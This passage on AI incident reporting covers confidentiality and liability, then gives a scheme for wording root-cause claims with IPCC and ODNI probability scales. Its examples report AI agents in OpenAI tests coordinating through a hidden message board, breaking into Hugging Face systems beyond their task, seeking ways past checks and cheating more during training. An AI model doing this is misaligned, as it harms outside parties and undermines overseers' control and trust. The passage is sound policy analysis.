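Compulsory investigation raises serious confidentiality concerns, mainly about publication, because the relevant records contain customers' conversations and commercial secrets. Ezell and colleagues suggest that reports contain redacted logs and that investigators see fuller ones, on the company's premises if necessary. They add that the public would then need some other check on the investigators, such as partial release of the data or regular reports on trends.

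The argument from liability is harder to answer. If a company admits in a root cause analysis that it ignored an alert, a plaintiff could use the admission as evidence. The Frontier Model Forum says that companies share less when they fear penalties or lawsuits, and Ezell and colleagues agree that legal uncertainty discourages full reporting. The Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice.

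When reporting is compulsory, a company cannot protect itself by staying silent, but it can avoid writing candid internal analyses, delete logs as soon as the law allows, or describe every cause as uncertain. Investigators therefore need rules on what companies must record, as well as the power to demand those records, because they cannot obtain documents that were never written.

Wei and Heim describe how American aviation separates voluntary incident reporting from enforcement. The aviation regulator handed its voluntary reporting system to NASA, which does not regulate airlines and can promise anonymity and some protection from liability. Other bodies investigate accidents and punish violations. Wei and Heim conclude that policymakers who want both learning and accountability may need a separate system for each.

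The same division would suit AI. Engineers could report near misses in confidence to a body that cannot fine their employer, while an investigator with legal powers examined the few incidents that did serious harm. Some conflicts would remain, because a near miss may turn out to be the first sign of a later attack. The confidential body would then hold evidence that the investigator needed, and the law would have to specify in advance whether the body could share it.

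## How to word a root-cause claim

Developers could use the scheme below to word their findings about causes. It is this reference's own synthesis and draws on accident investigation, climate science and American intelligence analysis, where people have long had to report uncertain findings to readers who wanted plain answers. No regulator or standards body has adopted it.

### What a full claim contains

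A developer who names a cause should give six pieces of information:

- the failure, and the alternative outcome to compare it with
- the suspected cause
- how often the failure occurs with that cause and without it
- how confident the investigators are that the cause was at work, and why
- which rival explanations they have tested, and which they have not
- what evidence would change the finding

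The hotel with the booking assistant could fit all six into a paragraph:

> Our assistant sometimes cancels one of a guest's two rooms, which it would not do without our instruction to remove duplicate bookings. It cancelled the room in 40 of 10,000 re-runs of this conversation, and in none of 10,000 re-runs without the instruction. Our logs show that the instruction was in force, and we put the probability that it caused this cancellation above 90%. Showing full names instead of surnames reduced the 40 cancellations to 15. We have not checked whether the booking system corrupted this guest's record, which happens about once in 100,000 bookings. We will revise this finding if it did, or if cancellations continue now that we have deleted the instruction.

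The opening sentence compares the assistant with and without the instruction, so it isn't a claim about why this run failed when others did not. The failure counts and the hotel's confidence are in separate sentences.

### Why "likely cause" is ambiguous

An investigator who writes "likely cause" may mean that the factor probably caused this failure, or that it usually produces this kind of failure when it is present. The hotel's instruction is a likely cause only in the first sense. A rare serving fault that makes a failure 90% likely, but accounts for only 8% of such failures, is a likely cause only in the second sense. The phrase can also mean the best of several candidates, even if that candidate is weak.

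A reader who knows that "likely" refers to confidence still cannot tell how much confidence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scale the Australian accident investigators borrowed, defines the word as a probability of at least 66% in its *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). American intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). It defines "likely" as 55 to 80%. The table applies each body's seven standard terms to the same probabilities. Where more than one IPCC term fits, it uses the narrowest.

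| Probability | IPCC | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | Very unlikely | Almost no chance |
| 15% | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
| 40% | About as likely as not | Unlikely |
| 50% | About as likely as not | Roughly even chance |
| 60% | About as likely as not | Likely |
| 85% | Likely | Very likely |
| 97% | Very likely | Almost certain |

The two bodies' scales agree only in the middle of their ranges. Neither scale suits failure rates. The IPCC's lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%, so it would apply equally to the hotel's 0.4% and to a failure that occurs once in 100 million conversations. Developers should give failure rates as counts and use the verbal scales only for their confidence in a cause.

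### Likelihood and the quality of the evidence

Both bodies also separate likelihood from confidence, which roughly means how good the evidence is. IPCC authors choose one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high", after judging the evidence and how well it agrees. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell them not to treat these levels as probabilities. ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

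An incident report has to convey how often the cause produces the failure, how likely it is that the cause was at work, and how good the evidence for those figures is. For example, a 99% probability calculated from a guessed error rate is high but rests on poor evidence. Because "confidence" can mean either the probability or the quality of the evidence, a developer can instead give the probability and then describe the evidence in plain words.

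Several other IPCC rules would improve incident reports. IPCC authors rate their certainty about a cause separately from their certainty about its effects. They don't use "about as likely as not" to mean that they have no idea, and they may state a finding as fact when the evidence for it is overwhelming. Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident. They suggest that members write down their own estimates before discussing them, which an incident team could do in five minutes.

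Developers who give a percentage should also explain where it came from. In *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, Dethier (2023) argues that the panel's likelihoods have no single standard interpretation because the panel calculates them with two incompatible kinds of statistics. He thinks they express only how well the evidence fits a hypothesis according to some scoring method. Developers can avoid this problem by saying whether a figure comes from re-runs, Bayes' rule or an engineer's judgement.

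### What readers make of the words

Publishing a scale does not ensure that readers use it. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) showed 223 volunteers 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and asked them to estimate the probability that the report's authors had in mind. Some saw only the words, some could also consult the IPCC's table of definitions, and the rest saw a numerical range beside each term.

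When the sentences gave no numbers, 53% of the volunteers' estimates fell outside the IPCC's ranges. A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%, although the IPCC defines it as more than 90%. The median estimate for "very unlikely" was 33%, although the term means less than 10%. If a company calls a repeat failure "very unlikely", half its readers may therefore think the chance is at least a third. One of the "very unlikely" sentences contained a confusing double negative, which may have raised the estimates.

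The table of definitions helped a little. Printing the ranges in the sentences helped more, cutting misreadings from 53% to 41% and the median for "very unlikely" to 17%. A later study of 10,000 people in 24 countries found a similar pattern. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, 27% interpreted the terms as the IPCC intended without the numbers, and 40% did with them. Carnegie Mellon University, where one of the researchers worked, reported that numbers doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme terms.

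Readers in these studies interpreted high and low probabilities as closer to the middle than they were. In an incident report, that would make a well-supported cause look less certain and a rare failure look more common. The experiments tested statements about the climate, so the size of the effect may differ for software. Budescu and colleagues also found that volunteers gave "likely" a higher value when the event was vague than when it was precise. Whatever the stated probability, "Gemini behaved unexpectedly" would be harder to interpret than "Gemini told a user to die".

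### Matching the verb to the evidence

Most readers will remember the verb and forget the figures, so the verb has to be right by itself.

| Wording | Evidence needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "caused" | The factor was present, the chance that this failure depended on it is above 90%, and no serious rival remains | The hotel's instruction and the cancelled room |
| "probably caused" | The factor was present, and that chance is between 50% and 90% | The hotel's surname-only list, at 63% |
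| "contributed to" | A controlled test shows that the factor raises the failure rate, but half or fewer of the failures depend on it, or nobody knows the share | Sentences in DeepSeek R1's reasoning whose removal cut its deception from 46.9% to 33% |
| "is consistent with" | The evidence fits the factor, but may fit an untested rival about as well | The compiler fault and complaints about Claude Opus 3 |
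| "not determined" | A list of what investigators tested and what they could not test | Gemini's threat, if replays had found nothing unusual |

The thresholds are conventions. A developer could use the Australian investigators' 66% instead of 50%, provided it prints the figure beside the finding.

When a controlled test is too expensive, but a known mechanism and a measured association both point to the same factor, it is fair to say that the factor "probably contributed to" the failure.

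Incident reports should avoid "may have contributed", because it is true of almost anything that investigators have not ruled out. In its summary of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI says that rewards for probing the test environment may have contributed. "Is consistent with" is no stronger, but it prompts the writer to name other causes that would also fit the evidence.

### "Isolated", "rare" and "edge case"

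A company that calls a failure isolated should say how thoroughly it searched for others. Even if it searched a million conversations and found none, the true rate could be three per million, or six if its search software catches only half of such failures. A lack of complaints is much weaker evidence than a search that finds nothing.

A claim that a failure is "rare" needs a rate and its denominator. OpenAI writes that it found "rare cases" of agents collaborating through side channels in training, but doesn't give the number of cases or runs. A single incident isn't enough to establish a rate. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that one unusual test with reduced safeguards is weak evidence of how often agents will behave this way.

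An edge case is a failure under unusual conditions, so a developer who uses the term should state the conditions and how often users encounter them. Claude Code's lost reasoning affected sessions left idle for over an hour, which can happen when a customer takes a lunch break, so that customer would not call it an edge case.

A company that calls a failure unexpected should say who did not expect it and what its other staff knew. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's responders already knew about the agents' message board in June.

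### Four statements rewritten

Anthropic's status page announced in September 2025 that an issue had "also been identified to impact Opus 3", although the evidence was only compatible with that. The notice should have read:

> Some users report poor replies from Claude Opus 3. The fault we confirmed on Haiku 3.5 could explain these reports, but so could other faults. We do not know how many replies the fault affected. Reproducing it on Opus 3 would settle whether it caused the poor replies.

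Customers would not have received a definite answer about whether to recheck the previous week's work, but the answer they received would have been true, and Anthropic would not have had to weaken its claim five days later.

OpenAI summarized the goblin case by saying it had rewarded metaphors containing creatures and that "from there, the goblins spread." This summary combines a well-supported claim with a weaker one. In the version below, *N*, *a* and *b* stand for figures that only OpenAI can supply.

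> In 76.2% of the *N* datasets we audited, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to favour replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins. This reward probably contributed to the rise in goblin mentions under that personality, from *a* to *b* per 10,000 replies. The rise elsewhere could have come from transfer from this training or from a cause that affected all replies. The habit may have started before GPT-5.1. We have not trained a model without the reward. If such a model showed the same rise, we would withdraw our claim that the reward contributed.

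The original is more fun to read, and its simple story of a reward with a side effect is easier for other developers to remember. The rewrite makes clear which half of that story they can rely on. It also moves one of OpenAI's caveats, that the habit may predate GPT-5.1, next to the claim it weakens.

Google said of Gemini's threat that language models "can sometimes respond with non-sensical responses". It could have said this instead, on the same day and with the same knowledge:

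> We have not determined why Gemini sent this message. We do not yet know how often it sends such messages, or whether something in this conversation made one more likely. We will replay the conversation and publish the results.

This wording would have produced worse headlines, since "Google does not know why" sounds more alarming than a remark about language models in general. But it would have committed Google to a test. If the replays had produced no threat, Google's final report could have kept "not determined" and added an upper limit on how often this conversation produces a threat.

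For the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI calls agents' attempts to look up solutions "a primary driver", and their persistence "another key driver". It does not say how it ranked them. A fuller statement would give up the ranking:

> We have found no single cause. About 700 of the tens of thousands of agents in these tests joined the attack. Their records show them looking for solutions, and for ways past a check they wrongly believed we had set up. The lack of our production instructions and software contributed. With both in place, the rate at which model *M* broke into systems outside its task fell from *a* to *b*. We also resumed testing on 7 July without understanding the agents' message board, and closing the board would probably have prevented an attack on this scale. Cheating became more common while we trained the main model. Our rewards may have taught it to cheat, but it may also have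 found more openings as it became more capable. We have not retrained a model to test these explanations.

The revised statement includes the company's own decision as well as the agents' behaviour, and it shows which claim rests on an experiment. It is too long for a headline, and a plaintiff could make more use of it in a lawsuit. It should also give the dates its evidence covers. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked outside investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July, so their findings about motive might not apply to May or June.

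### First reports, final reports and corrections

A first report can state plainly what happened, but it should rarely go beyond "is consistent with" or "not determined" about causes. In its first account of the attack, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called its findings preliminary but also wrote "All evidence suggests" that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution". Five weeks later, it reported that in many cases the agents had already found the correct answer days earlier.

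OpenAI added dated updates to the top of its first account, which is good practice. But the 26 August update only links to the new findings, so readers of the original text get no warning that the explanation of motive has changed. ODNI requires analysts to say how a major judgement differs from earlier published ones and how new information or reasoning led to it. Developers could do the same in two sentences.

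Hugging Face was more explicit about its changes. Dubach describes how it corrected the incident's length by distinguishing the campaign, which lasted about four and a half days, from the two and a half days inside its own systems. It also replaced its claim that the agents had reached answer keys with a weaker one about apparent connections to the tests. He argues that "The failure would be changing the claims silently," and that corrections like these are not a failure of public reporting.

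Dubach labels each claim as confirmed, assessed, unknown or corrected. The labels are easy to apply, but "assessed" covers both strong and weak inferences. "Corrected" describes a change to the claim rather than the strength of its evidence, so a corrected claim may be confirmed or still in doubt. A developer could grade the evidence with the verbs in the table and record corrections in a dated list of changes.

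### What a regulator's form could require

Regulators could make each of the six elements a field in the incident report form. Most of them would fit into the root cause analysis that the European code of practice already requires in companies' final reports.

| Field | First report | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, and what to compare it with | Required | Required |
| Suspected cause, with one of the five wordings | Optional | Required; "not determined" allowed |
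| Failures and runs, with and without the cause, and the model version | If measured | Required, or the reason for the gap |
| Confidence in the cause, and the evidence for it | If a cause is named | Required |
| Rivals tested and untested | List | List with results |
| Evidence that would change the finding | Optional | Required |
| Changes since the last report | None | Required, with dates |

Any official could send back a report that says "caused" but leaves the field for test results blank. The regulator would still need experts to repeat a sample of the tests.

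### Objections

A developer that dislikes the answer could misuse careful wording by writing "not determined" and ending its investigation. The form makes this harder by including a question about what the company tested, and a regulator could audit any developer whose investigations nearly always end that way. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements to reduce the risk of being wrong, and the same rule should apply here. But a company still chooses which tests to run, and wording rules can't make it run tests that might embarrass it.

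Numbers can suggest more precision than the evidence supports. The hotel's 0.4% comes from 40 cancellations, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.3% to 0.5%, and even that assumes the copied system behaves like the real one. Investigators should therefore publish the counts and a range. Budescu and colleagues recommend making the range as wide as the uncertainty, and found that readers given narrower ranges gave narrower estimates. An investigator with no basis for a number should describe the evidence in words. Numbers also let others check a company's judgement later, because about four in five of the causes it rated 80% probable should hold up under further investigation.

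The worry about lawsuits is harder to dismiss. If the hotel writes that there is a 63% chance its surname list made the difference, a plaintiff can cite a figure above the 50% threshold in civil cases. Vaguer wording offers limited protection if a court can demand the underlying records, but a company's lawyers will still prefer it. The solution has to come from law. For example, lawmakers could extend to AI reports the rule that keeps American accident reports out of civil claims for damages. Until then, companies will probably give regulators fuller statements than they publish.

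Detail can also help attackers, especially when the trigger is a prompt that anyone could copy. A developer can publish most of the six elements, including failure rates and rival explanations, without the exact input. It can also publish the details later. In its first account, OpenAI did not name the software its agents had exploited, though it had already told the vendor about the flaw. It named the software a week later. A developer that withholds an input should say so and give it to the regulator, because outsiders cannot repeat a test without it.
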